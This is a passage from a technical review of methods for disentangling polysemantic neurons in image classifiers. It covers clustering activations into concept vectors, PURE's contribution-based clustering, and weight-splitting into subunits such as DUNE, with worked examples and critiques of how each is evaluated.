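where mⱼ is the centre of cluster j. Its purpose here is to provide these centres, which make it easy to find and remove outliers, the images far from the centre of their own cluster. The appendix describes k-means as using Ward linkage again. K-means has no linkage rule, so this probably refers to the goal that the two methods share, keeping squared distances within clusters small. The paper also gives no cutoff for outliers, so anyone repeating the work has to consult the published code or choose one.

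After removing outliers, the team discarded every cluster with fewer than five images. They took the idea of removing outliers from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which looks for the concepts that matter to a class by cutting its images into segments and clustering them. There, a segment unlike the rest of its cluster is probably either meaningless or an example of something rare in the class, such as grass in a single photograph of a police van. The case for removing outliers is weaker for a neuron's top images, because they all activate the neuron strongly, so an unusual image may be the only evidence of a rare role.

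### Turning each cluster into a vector

For each remaining cluster, the researcher averages the activation vectors and scales the result to length 1:

mⱼ = (1 / |cⱼ|) Σ_{i in cⱼ} φ(xᵢ), vⱼ = mⱼ / ‖mⱼ‖,

where cⱼ is the set of images left in cluster j. The vector vⱼ is the concept vector. Averaging keeps what the images have in common and weakens whatever appears in only a few of them. Scaling removes the overall strength of activation, so that projections onto different concept vectors are comparable.

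For example, a layer with three neurons might produce activations of (4, 3, 0) for every apple image and (4, 0, 3) for every sports image. The first neuron is mixed because its activation is 4 for both. The concept vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for apples and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for sports. The projection on the apple vector is 5 for an apple image and 3.2 for a sports image, so the apple vector separates two kinds of image that the first neuron can't.

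The separation is incomplete, because both concept vectors still have their largest weight on the mixed neuron, and their cosine similarity is 0.64. A linear classifier trained to tell the apple images from the sports images, as is done to find a concept activation vector, could not use the first neuron to distinguish them, because its value never changes. The averaging method doesn't compare a cluster with other images, so it keeps everything the cluster's images share, including what they share with the other cluster. Because ReLU activations are never negative, the mean has no negative entries, so activity in a neuron can never count as evidence against a concept.

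### Three neurons in Mixed_7b

The main example is neuron 35, which responds to apples and sports. With the threshold at 15, O'Mahony and colleagues dropped the neuron's small cluster of net-like images and calculated one concept vector for apples and another for sports.

Only 52 of the 100 images were left by then. Not counting the three net images, the procedure had removed about 45 of the images that activate the neuron most. The two vectors therefore describe about half of the neuron's strongest responses. The other half may contain weaker examples of the same two roles, other roles, or a mixture, but the paper doesn't describe the discarded images.

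Neuron 16 responds to elliptical shapes on many kinds of object. The same procedure finds one cluster for this neuron and so produces a single concept vector. This is encouraging, because grouping the images by object would have produced several. Neuron 13, whose top images have dark backgrounds, also gets one vector, while neuron 5 gets separate vectors for peacocks and vans.

Neuron 1 is a less clear case. It has one cluster for scuba divers and one for general underwater scenes, which the researchers don't regard as entirely different concepts. They connect the example to the facets that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2016, and suggest that concepts may vary continuously across the activation space. If so, the number of concept vectors depends partly on how much detail the researcher wants.

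### How the threshold determines the number of concepts

The dendrograms for neurons 35 and 1 show that the number of concept vectors can depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 15, both neurons have two concept vectors. At 20, neuron 35 would still have two, but neuron 1 would have only one, for underwater scenes in general.

Many people would probably prefer a threshold of 20, which separates apples from sports, keeps divers and coral together, and avoids creating a small net cluster that would be discarded. But dendrograms for only two neurons can't show whether 20 would suit the rest of the layer. The range of thresholds over which a split lasts may be more useful. The split between apples and sports lasts for about 12 units of distance, from 16 to 28, while the split between divers and coral lasts for only about 3, from 14 to 17. This fits the impression that apples and sports are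 less closely related.

The threshold can't simply be carried over to another experiment. The researchers note that it has to suit the layer, since layers differ in the size of their activations. With Ward linkage it also depends on the number of images. Standard software usually draws a merger at the height

h = √(2 |A| |B| / (|A| + |B|)) · ‖m_A − m_B‖,

which for two single images is just the distance between them. For two clusters of 50 images, the square root is about 7.1, so they stay separate at a threshold of 15 if their centres are more than about 2.1 apart. A cluster of three images next to one of 50 needs a gap of about 6.3. Small roles therefore have to be much more distinctive than large ones to get a cluster at all, even before the rule about five images applies. If a researcher took the top 200 images instead of 100 and the clusters simply doubled in size, every height between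 them would grow by a factor of √2, and a threshold of 15 would have to become about 21 to give the same clusters.

Gupta and Kumar instead choose the number of clusters from the data. This avoids setting a distance threshold by hand, but their search starts at two clusters, so it would have to split neuron 16's top images, while a threshold can leave them in one cluster.

### Images, visualisations and distances

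To see what the new vectors represent, O'Mahony and colleagues searched the dataset for the images with the largest projections onto each one, much as one would look at a neuron's top images. For neuron 35, the top images showed apples for one vector and sports for the other. Because the search covers the whole dataset, a badly chosen average could have turned up images of something else. But some of the agreement is automatic, since the dataset includes the images used to calculate the vectors, and new images would have made a stricter test.

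The team also used Lucent, a feature visualisation library, to generate images for neuron 35 and its two vectors. The neuron's own image was uninterpretable. The image for the apple vector contained round shapes with a hollow where the stem would be, and the one for the sports vector contained large green areas like football or baseball fields.

Photographs of matches usually show grass, players and a ball, and often a crowd, so an average over them includes all of these. The second image suggests that grass has a large share in the vector, so the name "sports" may be inaccurate. An empty lawn might then have a large projection onto the vector, while an indoor basketball game might not. People base the label on what they notice in the photographs, but the vector may represent something else that often appears with it.

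Finally, the team compared distances among the 52 images left for neuron 35. Images from different clusters were considerably further apart than images from the same cluster. Any working clustering method will produce this pattern, because it groups images to keep the distances within each cluster small, and removing the outliers reduces those distances further.

Bíla and Farkaš found the same effect in *In Search of Meaning*, in a pilot study with networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained some classifiers to detect human-defined concepts and others to detect clusters that an algorithm had found in the same activations. The cluster classifiers were more accurate, which they attribute to the members of a cluster naturally lying close together. Images of a real concept may be scattered, so it isn't known in advance whether they can be separated. Tight clusters show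 that the activations contain groups, but other evidence, such as people's judgements, is needed to show that the groups are concepts.

### The study with eight participants

O'Mahony and colleagues therefore asked eight people, three of them experts in the field, to answer ten questions about the images with the largest projections. To avoid picking favourable cases, they chose the images at random and used concept vectors from the first eight neurons in the layer, so the study didn't include neuron 35, the paper's main example.

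Eight participants answered four questions that tested whether the images for a vector belong together. In each question, they had to find the intruder, an image that came from a different concept vector of the same neuron. All eight answered every question correctly. Guessing can't explain this, but four questions cover only a few vectors, and some intruders may have been very easy to spot even if the vectors were poor, as a van would be among peacocks.

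The other six questions tested whether people could understand the concepts. For two of them, participants wrote their own labels. For the other four, they said whether they agreed with a label the researchers had supplied. The eight participants agreed 97% of the time, or in 31 of 32 answers. The one disagreement came from an expert who wanted to replace "curvy" with "sinusoidal".

Agreeing with a suggested label is easier than thinking of the same one independently. In the study by Ghorbani and colleagues, 30 participants described groups of image segments in one word, and on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it. This figure and the 97% come from different methods and materials, so they can't be used to rank the concepts, but they suggest that the 97% would have been lower if participants had had to name everything themselves.

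The study's main weakness is that it has no baseline, because the researchers didn't ask the same questions about the top images of the original, unsplit neurons. Several of the first eight neurons might have scored well without splitting, as neurons 13 and 16 probably would, and even a mixed neuron's images can score well if one role dominates. The results therefore show that people find the images for these vectors coherent, but not how much of that coherence the method added. Ghorbani and colleagues did include a comparison in their intruder test, though a different one. Participants scored 99% on the discovered concepts and 97% on concepts that people had labelled by hand. The questions were too easy to measure a difference, but the 97% does provide a standard for judging the 99%. Later researchers have run larger studies with people.

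### Why the cosine comparison is weak evidence

O'Mahony and colleagues found that the images in a cluster have far higher projections and cosine similarities with the cluster's concept vector than with the neuron's own direction. They present this as confirmation that the concept vectors fit the images better. The vectors do fit better, but this result was almost guaranteed.

For the projections, this follows from the definition of the mean. Let m be the mean activation vector of a cluster and u any direction of length 1. The average projection of the images onto u is m · u, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

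m · u ≤ ‖m‖.

The concept vector v = m / ‖m‖ reaches this maximum, since m · v = ‖m‖. No neuron or other direction can have a higher average projection for these images. The neuron could match it only if every other neuron had an average activation of zero.

Nearly the same holds for cosine similarity. Researchers in text retrieval have long summarised groups of documents with normalised cluster means, which they also call concept vectors. *Concept decomposition using clustering*, a patent, describes such a vector as the one closest in cosine similarity to all the documents in its cluster. This is exactly true if all the vectors have length 1 before averaging. O'Mahony and colleagues averaged them at their original lengths, so images that activate the layer strongly count for more, and the mean may fall slightly short of the highest possible cosine similarity. The neuron's own direction is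 still a much poorer match for the images. If all 2,048 neurons were equally active, the cosine between an image and any one neuron would be 1/√2048, or about 0.02. If one neuron were ten times as active as each of the others, its cosine would still be only about 0.22.

Each image also counts towards the mean with which it is compared. Dhillon, Guan and Kogan, in *Iterative Clustering of High Dimensional Text Data Augmented by Local Search*, separate this effect from the rest. Let the vectors x in a cluster have length 1, and let s be their sum. The cosine between one of them and the cluster's concept vector is

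x · s / ‖s‖ = 1 / ‖s‖ + Σ_{y ≠ x} x · y / ‖s‖.

The first term is the vector's similarity to itself. Suppose a cluster had five images, the minimum, and their activation vectors were all at right angles to each other. Then ‖s‖ would be √5, and each image would have a cosine of 0.45 with the mean, entirely because of the first term. With 25 such images, the cosine would be 0.2.

Dhillon and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They took ten documents from each of three clearly different collections and divided the 30 documents into arbitrary groups. They then ran a version of k-means that moves each document to the group with the most similar mean. In 96% of 1,000 attempts, no document moved, because each was already most similar to the mean of its own group. Activation vectors of images have more in common than short lists of words do, so a single image probably has less effect in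 Mixed_7b. But an arbitrary group of images would still outperform the neuron's direction, for the reasons above.

In the team's own results, neuron 16 has only one concept vector, so there was nothing to separate. That vector, too, has a much higher cosine similarity to the top images than the neuron does, because it uses 2,048 neurons instead of one.

A fairer baseline than the neuron would be the mean of all the top images before clustering. In the three-neuron example, this unsplit mean is (4, 1.5, 1.5). An apple image has a cosine of 0.8 with the mixed neuron, 0.91 with the unsplit mean and 1 with the apple vector. More than half of the apple vector's gain over the neuron therefore comes from averaging the top images, before apples are separated from sports. A test on Inception V3 could measure the gain over the unsplit mean on images that weren't used to calculate the vectors, and compare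 it with the gain from splitting the top images at random.

### How irrelevant content shapes the clusters

A better test could replace the cosine test used in the evaluation, but pooling over the whole image is a problem with the method itself. The clusters are meant to reflect different reasons why a neuron activates, but the activation vectors represent everything in the image, including parts unrelated to the neuron's activation.

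Suppose an object fills a fraction p of an image and the background fills the rest. If o is the average activation vector over the object and b the average over the background, the pooled vector is roughly

φ(x) = p·o + (1 − p)·b.

Two images with the same object and different backgrounds are then (1 − p)‖b₁ − b₂‖ apart, while two images with different objects and the same background are p‖o₁ − o₂‖ apart. For an object that fills an eighth of the picture, a difference in background counts seven times as much as an equal difference between objects. These distances are only approximate in real layers, where activations at one location also depend on the surroundings, but the imbalance remains. The clusters may therefore follow the background even if the neuron responds only to the object.

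Dreyer and colleagues found this problem with whole-image activations in ResNets. In ResNet-101, neuron 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon, which takes up a small part of most of its top images. Some pairs of these images had very different activations because one image also contained an aeroplane or a boat. In ResNet-50, the team clustered each neuron's top images by their activations. For some neurons, many of the images came from a single class, such as custard apples for neuron 143 and lacewings, a kind of insect, for neuron 614. Images of the same class share many features, so they formed one cluster, and all the other images formed the second. When most of the images came from different classes, as with neuron 1147, the clusters were noisy.

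These examples don't show that the vectors for neuron 35 are wrong, because they come from other networks and the ResNet-50 clusterings had exactly two clusters each. Apples and sports differ in both object and background, and either difference would be enough to separate them. The danger is greater for neurons like neuron 1, because the clusters look the same whether the neuron also detects the diver or the diver just happens to be in the water.

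One remedy is to cluster parts of images. Ghorbani and colleagues cut each image into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, enlarged every segment to the size of a full image, and ran it through Inception V3 separately. The network then processes a segment with an apple without the apple's background. This requires many more passes through the network, and the enlargement ignores the segment's proportions, which can distort its contents. Dreyer and colleagues kept the whole images but clustered them by how much each neuron in the preceding layer contributed to the activation, which gave clearer groups than clustering by activations.

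## Clustering by the inputs that drive the neuron

O'Mahony and colleagues describe each top image by everything the layer detects in it. Dreyer and colleagues developed PURE ("Purifying Representations"), which uses only what made one particular neuron activate. They assume that each role of a neuron has its own circuit, a set of connected neurons in earlier layers that together perform one task. A neuron would then have mixed roles because several circuits run through it.

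One example is a neuron that responds to shaggy dogs and to mazes. If the assumption is right, one group of earlier neurons, perhaps fur detectors, drives it in the dog photographs, and another, perhaps detectors of parallel walls, drives it in the maze photographs. A complete circuit would reach back to the pixels, but the analysis covers only the layer just before the neuron.

### Calculating the contributions

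Neuron k computes a weighted sum of the activations aᵢ in the preceding layer and passes it through a ReLU. Leaving out the bias, a constant that many layers add to the sum,

zₖ = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ, Aₖ = max(0, zₖ),

where wᵢ is the weight from neuron i. Neuron i adds wᵢaᵢ to the sum, so this product is its contribution. Software can calculate it without looking up the weights, by multiplying aᵢ by the gradient of Aₖ. Whenever zₖ is positive, as it is for any image that activates the neuron, the gradient equals wᵢ and

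rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂aᵢ = wᵢaᵢ.

The contribution vector is the list of all rᵢ. Its entries add up to the neuron's activation, and an entry is negative if its preceding neuron lowers that activation. In a convolutional layer, summing the products over all locations gives one entry per preceding neuron.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the team also used to crop the images, leads to the same vector. It starts with a score Rⱼ for each neuron j in the upper layer and passes the scores down in proportion to what each lower neuron i supplied:

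Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the part of zⱼ that comes from neuron i. To explain neuron k alone, the researcher sets Rₖ to Aₖ and every other Rⱼ to zero. The sum then has a single term, (wᵢaᵢ / zₖ) Aₖ, which is wᵢaᵢ because Aₖ equals zₖ. This works only for the basic rule. There are refined rules for particular kinds of layer, and these can distribute the activation differently. Dreyer and colleagues chose activation times gradient because it is efficient and widely applicable, and they left a comparison of attribution methods to future work.

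For a single weighted sum, the squared distance between the contribution vectors of two images is

‖r − r′‖² = Σᵢ wᵢ² (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)².

This is the squared distance between the activation vectors of the preceding layer after scaling each axis by the neuron's weight for that input. Preceding neurons with large weights contribute more to the distance, and those with a weight of zero contribute nothing.

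For example, suppose the preceding layer has one neuron each for fur, walls and sky, and neuron k gives them weights of 1, 1 and 0. A dog outdoors produces activations of (5, 0, 9), a dog indoors (5, 0, 0) and a maze outdoors (0, 5, 9). The outdoor dog's activations are closer to the maze's (a distance of about 7.1) than to the indoor dog's (9). Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contribution vectors of (5, 0, 0) for both dogs and (0, 5, 0) for the maze, so the dogs coincide and the maze remains about 7.1 away.

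Whole-image activations had the same problem with neuron 1028 in ResNet-101, the detector of vegetation on the horizon, when a picture also contained an aeroplane or a boat. An aeroplane affects the contribution vector only to the extent that the neurons responding to it also feed neuron 1028. (In ResNet-50, the neuron with this number is unrelated and responds to human arms.)

### Virtual neurons

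To apply PURE, a researcher ranks the images by the neuron's highest activation at any location and keeps the top 100. Each image needs one partial backward pass, a gradient calculation that starts at the neuron and stops at the preceding layer. This gives 100 contribution vectors, which k-means sorts into a number of clusters that the researcher chose in advance, usually two. The centre of each cluster, its centroid, represents one virtual neuron. To find out which role is active in a new image x, the researcher calculates its contribution vector r(x) and picks the nearest centroid,

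j* = argminⱼ ‖r(x) − cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ is the centroid of cluster j.

Dreyer and colleagues say that PURE takes slightly more computation than clustering activations. A forward pass gives the activations of all neurons at once, but the contributions must be computed separately for each neuron, so processing a layer of 2,048 neurons takes 204,800 short backward passes. PURE doesn't need CLIP or any other outside model. The team's published code uses CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings only at the end, to evaluate the clusters.

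In ResNet-50, PURE separated printed letters from orcas for neuron 1381, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs for neuron 915. The team chose these examples because their contribution vectors form clearly separate groups. Among the five randomly drawn neurons, a less favourable sample, three were mixed. PURE separated the roles of two of them well, but not those of neuron 141, which seems to have more than two roles.

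A virtual neuron differs from the concept vectors described so far. O'Mahony and colleagues' apple vector is a direction in the neuron's own layer, and researchers can project any image onto it. A PURE centroid has one entry for each neuron in the preceding layer, and each entry is that neuron's contribution to a particular neuron k. Researchers can't use a maze centroid to find all the mazes in a dataset, because a maze that doesn't activate neuron k won't have the contributions that define the cluster. They also can't directly compare the dog roles of two neurons, because each neuron's weights scale the axes differently.

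The rule also assigns each new image entirely to one cluster. In the three-neuron example, an image of a dog sitting in a maze would have contributions of (5, 5, 0), which is equally far from both centroids, but the rule would still assign it to one of them. An image that activates the neuron for some third reason also goes to the nearer centroid. A limit on the distance could flag such images, but the published procedure doesn't include one.

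Hesse and colleagues accept that virtual neurons can help classify which concept is active, but object that these units aren't part of the network, which makes standard tools such as feature visualisation difficult or even impossible to use. "Impossible" may be too strong, since an optimiser could try to build an image that activates the neuron while keeping the contribution vector close to one centroid, though this would be a new technique and might not work well. Bağcı and colleagues make a similar point about steering, in which a researcher changes a model's output by altering activations, because the network has no separate dog unit to turn down. However, PURE leaves the network and its predictions unchanged.

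### Comparison with activation clustering

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used k-means to cluster each neuron's top 100 images in three ways: by contribution vectors, by activation vectors from the neuron's own layer, and by DINOv2 embeddings. They judged the clusters by the CLIP distances between the cropped images, which should be small within clusters and large between them.

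DINOv2 served as a reference for good visual separation. It was given cropped images, while the other two methods used activations and contributions from the full images. It takes too much computation for routine use because every image has to be cropped and run through a second large network.

With two clusters in ResNet-101, contribution vectors separated the images better than activation vectors did and almost as well as DINOv2. They also did better than activation vectors in the other two networks and with three, four and five clusters. This consistency is good evidence that contributions are better than activations for finding groups of images that look alike.

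The source of the advantage is less clear. Unlike activation clustering, PURE uses the preceding layer instead of the neuron's own and weights each activation by its effect on the neuron. Clustering the unweighted activations of the preceding layer would show how much each change matters, but the study didn't include this test. The cropping may also favour PURE, because it was based on relevance propagation, which is closely related to the contributions that PURE uses. The activation vectors still reflected the backgrounds that were cropped out of CLIP's inputs. Removing the background is reasonable when the aim is to explain the neuron, but activation vectors calculated from the cropped images would have been a stronger baseline.

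All three methods used plain k-means, so the comparison concerns only the vectors. O'Mahony and colleagues also removed outliers and discarded small clusters, which might have made their groups more coherent while leaving out many images.

#### More than two clusters

As the number of clusters increased, the distances within them generally fell. This would happen with almost any data, because the members of smaller clusters are usually more alike. The distances between clusters often fell too, which Dreyer and colleagues interpret as a sign that most neurons have only one role.

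However, a neuron with two roles would show the same pattern. Suppose that its two roles are equally common, that two images of the same role are a apart on average, and that images of different roles are b apart. With two clusters, the average distance between clusters is b. With four clusters, each role occupies two, and a third of the pairs in different clusters now share a role. The average drops to

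(a + 2b) / 3.

The fall therefore suggests that few neurons have more than two roles, but it can't show whether a neuron has one role or two. The separation scores are more direct evidence of that, and they improved greatly for only a few hundred neurons in ResNet-50.

#### Comparing distances without clusters

The team also compared the distances between images directly, which avoids dependence on k-means. For each neuron, they took the top 50 images, which form 1,225 pairs, and measured the distance between the images in each pair using CLIP, the contribution vectors and the activation vectors. In all three networks, the contribution distances correlated more strongly with the CLIP distances than the activation distances did.

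If the team pooled the pairs from all neurons, some of this correlation may reflect differences between neurons. A neuron with nearly identical top images would have small distances by any measure, and one with varied images would have large distances. The correlation could then be high even if the contributions ranked the pairs within each neuron poorly. Calculating the correlation separately for each neuron would rule this out.

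### When one class dominates

Contribution vectors share a weakness with activation vectors, which is that k-means tends to separate one class from everything else when that class dominates a neuron's top images. In ResNet-50, this happened again with the lacewings of neuron 614 and with the buckeyes, a kind of horse chestnut, of neuron 1055. CLIP divides the same images differently.

The weights can't prevent this, because they only remove content that the neuron ignores. Two photographs of lacewings also have much in common in the parts that do drive the neuron. K-means then favours separating the large, compact group. Suppose that 60 of the 100 images show lacewings, 20 show other things with the same role, and 20 represent a second role. Let e be the distance from the lacewings to the other images of their role, and d the distance from the second role to either group. For simplicity,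 ignore the variation inside each group. The correct split, with the first two groups together, leaves a total squared distance to the cluster centres of

(60 · 20 / 80) e² = 15e²,

while separating the lacewings from everything else leaves

(20 · 20 / 40) d² = 10d².

K-means prefers the wrong split once e exceeds about 0.82d. If there were only 20 lacewings, e would have to exceed d.

Researchers could reduce the problem by limiting how many top images may come from one class, although this requires class labels. They could also allow more than two clusters, so that the images without lacewings don't all have to share one. But the disagreement with CLIP doesn't prove that the lacewing cluster is a mistake. The network may use a separate set of inputs for lacewings, in which case PURE would be right to separate them, even if the neuron responds to something they share with other images.

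### Later versions

PURE requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) applies much the same idea to language models without fixing this number. The method multiplies each number entering a neuron by the corresponding weight, which gives the same products wᵢaᵢ, and then clusters them hierarchically with a distance threshold of 0.5. The hierarchy also shows which roles are related. However, the threshold must still be picked by hand, much like the one O'Mahony and colleagues used.

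Bağcı and colleagues chose HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, determines the number of groups from the data and leaves out ambiguous points. A researcher still has to set the minimum cluster size, and smaller values produce more clusters. They also scale every contribution vector to length 1, so that the clusters reflect which neurons contributed and not how strongly. This matters more for them than for PURE, because PURE uses the top 100 images, which all activate the neuron strongly, while their 400,000 activations per unit include much weaker ones.

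Their study also contains the nearest thing to a repeat of the ResNet comparison, this time on the vision transformer DINOv2. They built one set of units from clusters of contributions and others from clusters of activations, and compared them on three measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence score | Similarity of a unit's 100 top images in DINOv2's own activation space | Activation clusters |
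| Ranking by vision-language models | Which of two sheets of nine top images looks more coherent to three models | Contribution clusters |
| Simulation score | How well one named concept predicts a unit's activations on new images | Contribution clusters |

Bağcı and colleagues had expected the activation clusters to do well on the coherence score, because their centres lie in the space the score uses. The last two measures support the 2024 result with a different network and different judges. However, some of the difference between the two kinds of vector may come from how the team built the units, because the activation clusters became directions in the layer, while the contribution clusters determined how to divide each neuron's weights.

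With the same division of weights, HDBSCAN did better than k-means on the first two measures and slightly worse on the simulation score. The choice of algorithm therefore has a less clear effect than the choice of what to cluster.

### Appearance or computation

The coherence score favours groups that form in DINOv2's activation space, and CLIP distances likewise favour groups of images that CLIP embeds close together. If neuron 271 really detects the triangles in dog ears and toy windmills, a method that correctly keeps the two together gets a worse score. The same could happen with neuron 1032 and its spreading lines, and with neuron 1121, whose role is hard to name and whose images CLIP tends to group by objects such as monkeys.

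Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage of evaluating with CLIP. They ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that differ in meaning "as seen by the model". They interpreted neuron 271 by looking at its images. A direct test would be to show the neuron plain triangles, windmills with rounded sails and dogs with floppy ears. If it responds to the triangles but much less to the other two, shape is the better explanation.

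Comparing images with CLIP shows whether a model trained on pictures and captions represents the images in a cluster similarly, which is useful when people need to name the cluster. The 2024 comparison is fairly convincing on that question, but CLIP can't show whether the network being studied processes the images in the same way. Naming the clusters with CLIP's text encoder, as Gupta and Kumar do, doesn't help much either, because "dog" and "windmill" would probably fit the two groups of neuron 271 better than "triangle". Dreyer and colleagues suggest human feedback and controlled settings for future tests. People may share CLIP's bias toward objects, so controlled images seem more promising for neurons of this kind.

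Clustering by contributions can also fail because it assumes that each role has exactly one circuit of its own. A single role may have several circuits. The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 combines separate detectors for heads facing left and right, so its contribution vectors could form two clusters even though it represents one concept. Two roles may also share the same inputs in the preceding layer. If a preceding neuron already responds to both cats and cars and supplies most of the activation, the contribution vectors for cats and cars will be nearly identical, and PURE won't separate them. Tracing the contributions further back might reveal where the two roles diverge, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits as a next step. But going further back could also split more neurons like the dog-head one, because different views of the same object have less in common in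 earlier layers.

Switching off the preceding neurons that contribute most to one centroid would be a weak test of the clusters. The contributions add up to the activation, so removing the largest ones from the dog cluster must reduce the neuron's response to dogs, whether or not dogs are a meaningful group.

The better way to cluster images depends on the purpose. Someone labeling neurons for human readers can reasonably group images by appearance, and may prefer to list dog ears and windmills separately even if the network detects triangles in both. To trace how the network reached a prediction, or to change part of that computation, it is better to start with contributions, because a split by appearance could divide a single mechanism in two. It would make sense to cluster both ways and inspect the neurons for which the results differ, since neither a CLIP score nor a contribution vector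 can resolve those cases alone.

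## Splitting a neuron into separate units by dividing its weights

PURE sorts a neuron's top images by the inputs that drive the neuron, without changing the network. Researchers can also use these inputs' contributions to split the neuron. If each role depends on its own group of preceding neurons, they can create a new unit for each role, connect it mainly to that group, and add the units together. As long as the new weights add up to the old ones, the total equals the neuron's original weighted sum, and the rest of the network works as before.

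Each new unit, or subunit, has its own activation, so a researcher can look at the images that activate it most, visualise it or switch it off. Hesse and colleagues developed a version that separates two roles and needs class labels. Bağcı and colleagues, including Hesse, later developed DUNE ("disentangling units with no error"), which separates any number of roles without labels.

The network has to add the subunits before it applies an activation function. Suppose two subunits have values of 3 and −2. Their sum is 1, and a ReLU leaves it at 1. Applying the ReLU to each subunit first would give 3 and 0, which add to 3. The subunits are therefore plain weighted sums, and they can be negative even in a network whose neurons can't have negative outputs.

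### Two subunits and a residual

Hesse and colleagues start with a neuron that their test marks as mixed for two classes, and they reuse the average relevance vectors from that test. They insert a new layer just before the neuron's layer. The new layer contains copies of all the other neurons, which pass on their values unchanged, and three units in place of the mixed one. Each of these three units starts with all of the mixed neuron's incoming weights, and the researchers then delete some of those weights.

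From the first subunit, they delete the weight from preceding neuron i if

ρ · R₂ᵢ > R₁ᵢ,

where R₁ᵢ and R₂ᵢ are the average contributions of neuron i for the two classes and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 and positive contributions, the weight goes if neuron i contributes more than twice as much for the second class as for the first. For the second subunit, they swap the classes. The third unit, the residual, keeps only the weights that neither comparison deletes.

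A weight that both subunits keep would count twice, so the network subtracts the residual:

original neuron = first subunit + second subunit − residual.

A weight that belongs to one class appears in one subunit and counts once. A shared weight appears in all three units and also counts once (1 + 1 − 1 = 1).

The team sets ρ automatically for each neuron. They try different values on the training images of the two classes, divide the size of the matching subunit's activation by that of the other subunit, and keep the value with the highest average ratio. The ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, so a few images on which the other subunit barely activates could determine the value of ρ.

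The method separates two classes at a time. Hesse and colleagues expect that repeating it would separate more classes, but each repetition would presumably add another residual.

### How DUNE divides each weight

DUNE has no residual. It uses HDBSCAN to cluster a neuron's contribution vectors. If there is only one cluster, the neuron stays whole. Otherwise, each cluster becomes a subunit.

HDBSCAN also gives every vector a probability of belonging to its cluster. DUNE averages the vectors in each cluster, weighting them by these probabilities so that uncertain members count for less, and scales the average to length 1. Let s(c, j) be the absolute value of entry j in the scaled average for cluster c. This score measures how much preceding neuron j matters to role c.

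The next step is to divide the weight Wⱼ from each preceding neuron j among the K subunits. A group S of subunits wins the weight if

ρ · (lowest s(c, j) inside S) > (highest s(c, j) outside S),

where ρ is again a margin between 0 and 1. If several groups satisfy this, the smallest one wins. Subunit c then receives

wⱼ(c) = Wⱼ / |S| if c is in S, and 0 if it isn't.

If no group wins, the weight counts as shared, and each subunit gets Wⱼ / K. In both cases the parts add up to Wⱼ.

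For example, suppose that a neuron responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and that one preceding neuron has scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 for these roles. With ρ = 0.5, the dog subunit doesn't get all the weight, because 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 is less than the violin score of 0.5. The dog and violin subunits get half each, because 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 is more than the ocean score of 0.1. With ρ = 0.9, the dog subunit gets all the weight, because 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 is more than 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, no role's score is high enough to exclude another, so each subunit gets a third. Larger values of ρ therefore concentrate the weight in fewer subunits.

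The neuron's bias b needs dividing too. Subunit c receives

b(c) = b · (1/d) Σⱼ wⱼ(c) / Wⱼ,

where d is the number of preceding neurons. In words, a subunit's share of the bias is the average of its shares of the weights.

### An example with three inputs

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (2, 1, 3) and no bias. Input 1 is active for concept A, input 2 for concept B, and input 3 for both. An image of A produces inputs (1, 0, 1), so the neuron's activation is 2 + 3 = 5. An image of B produces inputs (0, 1, 1), so the activation is 1 + 3 = 4.

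The first method produces subunits with weights (2, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) and a residual with weights (0, 0, 3). DUNE, with a margin of 0.5, produces subunits with weights (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 1, 1.5). If the neuron had a bias of 2, each DUNE subunit would get a bias of 1, because its shares of the neuron's three weights average one half.

| Image | Original neuron | Subunits A and B, then residual | DUNE subunits A and B |
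|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 5 | 5 + 3 − 3 = 5 | 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 |
| Concept B | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 = 4 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |

Both methods reproduce the original activations, but neither fully separates the roles. Input 3 is active for both concepts, so its weight also activates the wrong subunit. With the residual, subunit B reaches 60% of the neuron's activation on an image of A, and subunit A reaches 75% on an image of B. DUNE halves these to 30% and 37.5%, but it also halves the shared input's contribution to the correct subunit. As a result, on an image that activates the neuron at 5, subunit A reaches only 3.5 with DUNE, compared with the full 5 with the residual.

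With more subunits, DUNE leaks less activation into each wrong subunit but more in total. If the neuron had eight roles and all of them used input 3, each subunit would get a weight of 0.375 for it. On an image of A, subunit A would have an activation of 2.375, and the other seven would have 0.375 each, or 2.625 together. Subunit A would still have by far the highest activation, even though more than half of the total would be in the wrong subunits.

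An image may also show both concepts. PURE has to assign it to one role, but DUNE's subunits can be active at the same time. For example, inputs of (1, 1, 1) give the subunits activations of 3.5 and 2.5, which add up to the neuron's 6.

#### When the margin is too exclusive

A high margin can make the wrong subunit more active, as the same example shows. The contribution vectors are (2, 0, 3) for A and (0, 1, 3) for B. Scaled to length 1, they become about (0.55, 0, 0.83) and (0, 0.32, 0.95), so input 3 has a slightly higher score for B, although it contributes 3 in both cases. With ρ = 0.9, the whole weight goes to subunit B, because 0.9 · 0.95 is about 0.85, which is above A's score of 0.83. The subunits are then (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and on an image of A, subunit B is more active than subunit A, at 3 against 2.

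Bağcı and colleagues choose ρ separately for each neuron from 20 values between 0.05 and 1. They keep the value that gives each subunit the largest advantage in activation over the others on its own cluster, averaged over clusters. This may not prevent the problem. If the advantage is a difference in activation, it averages 1.5 in the example whether the subunits share input 3 or B takes all of it, because B gains as much as A loses.

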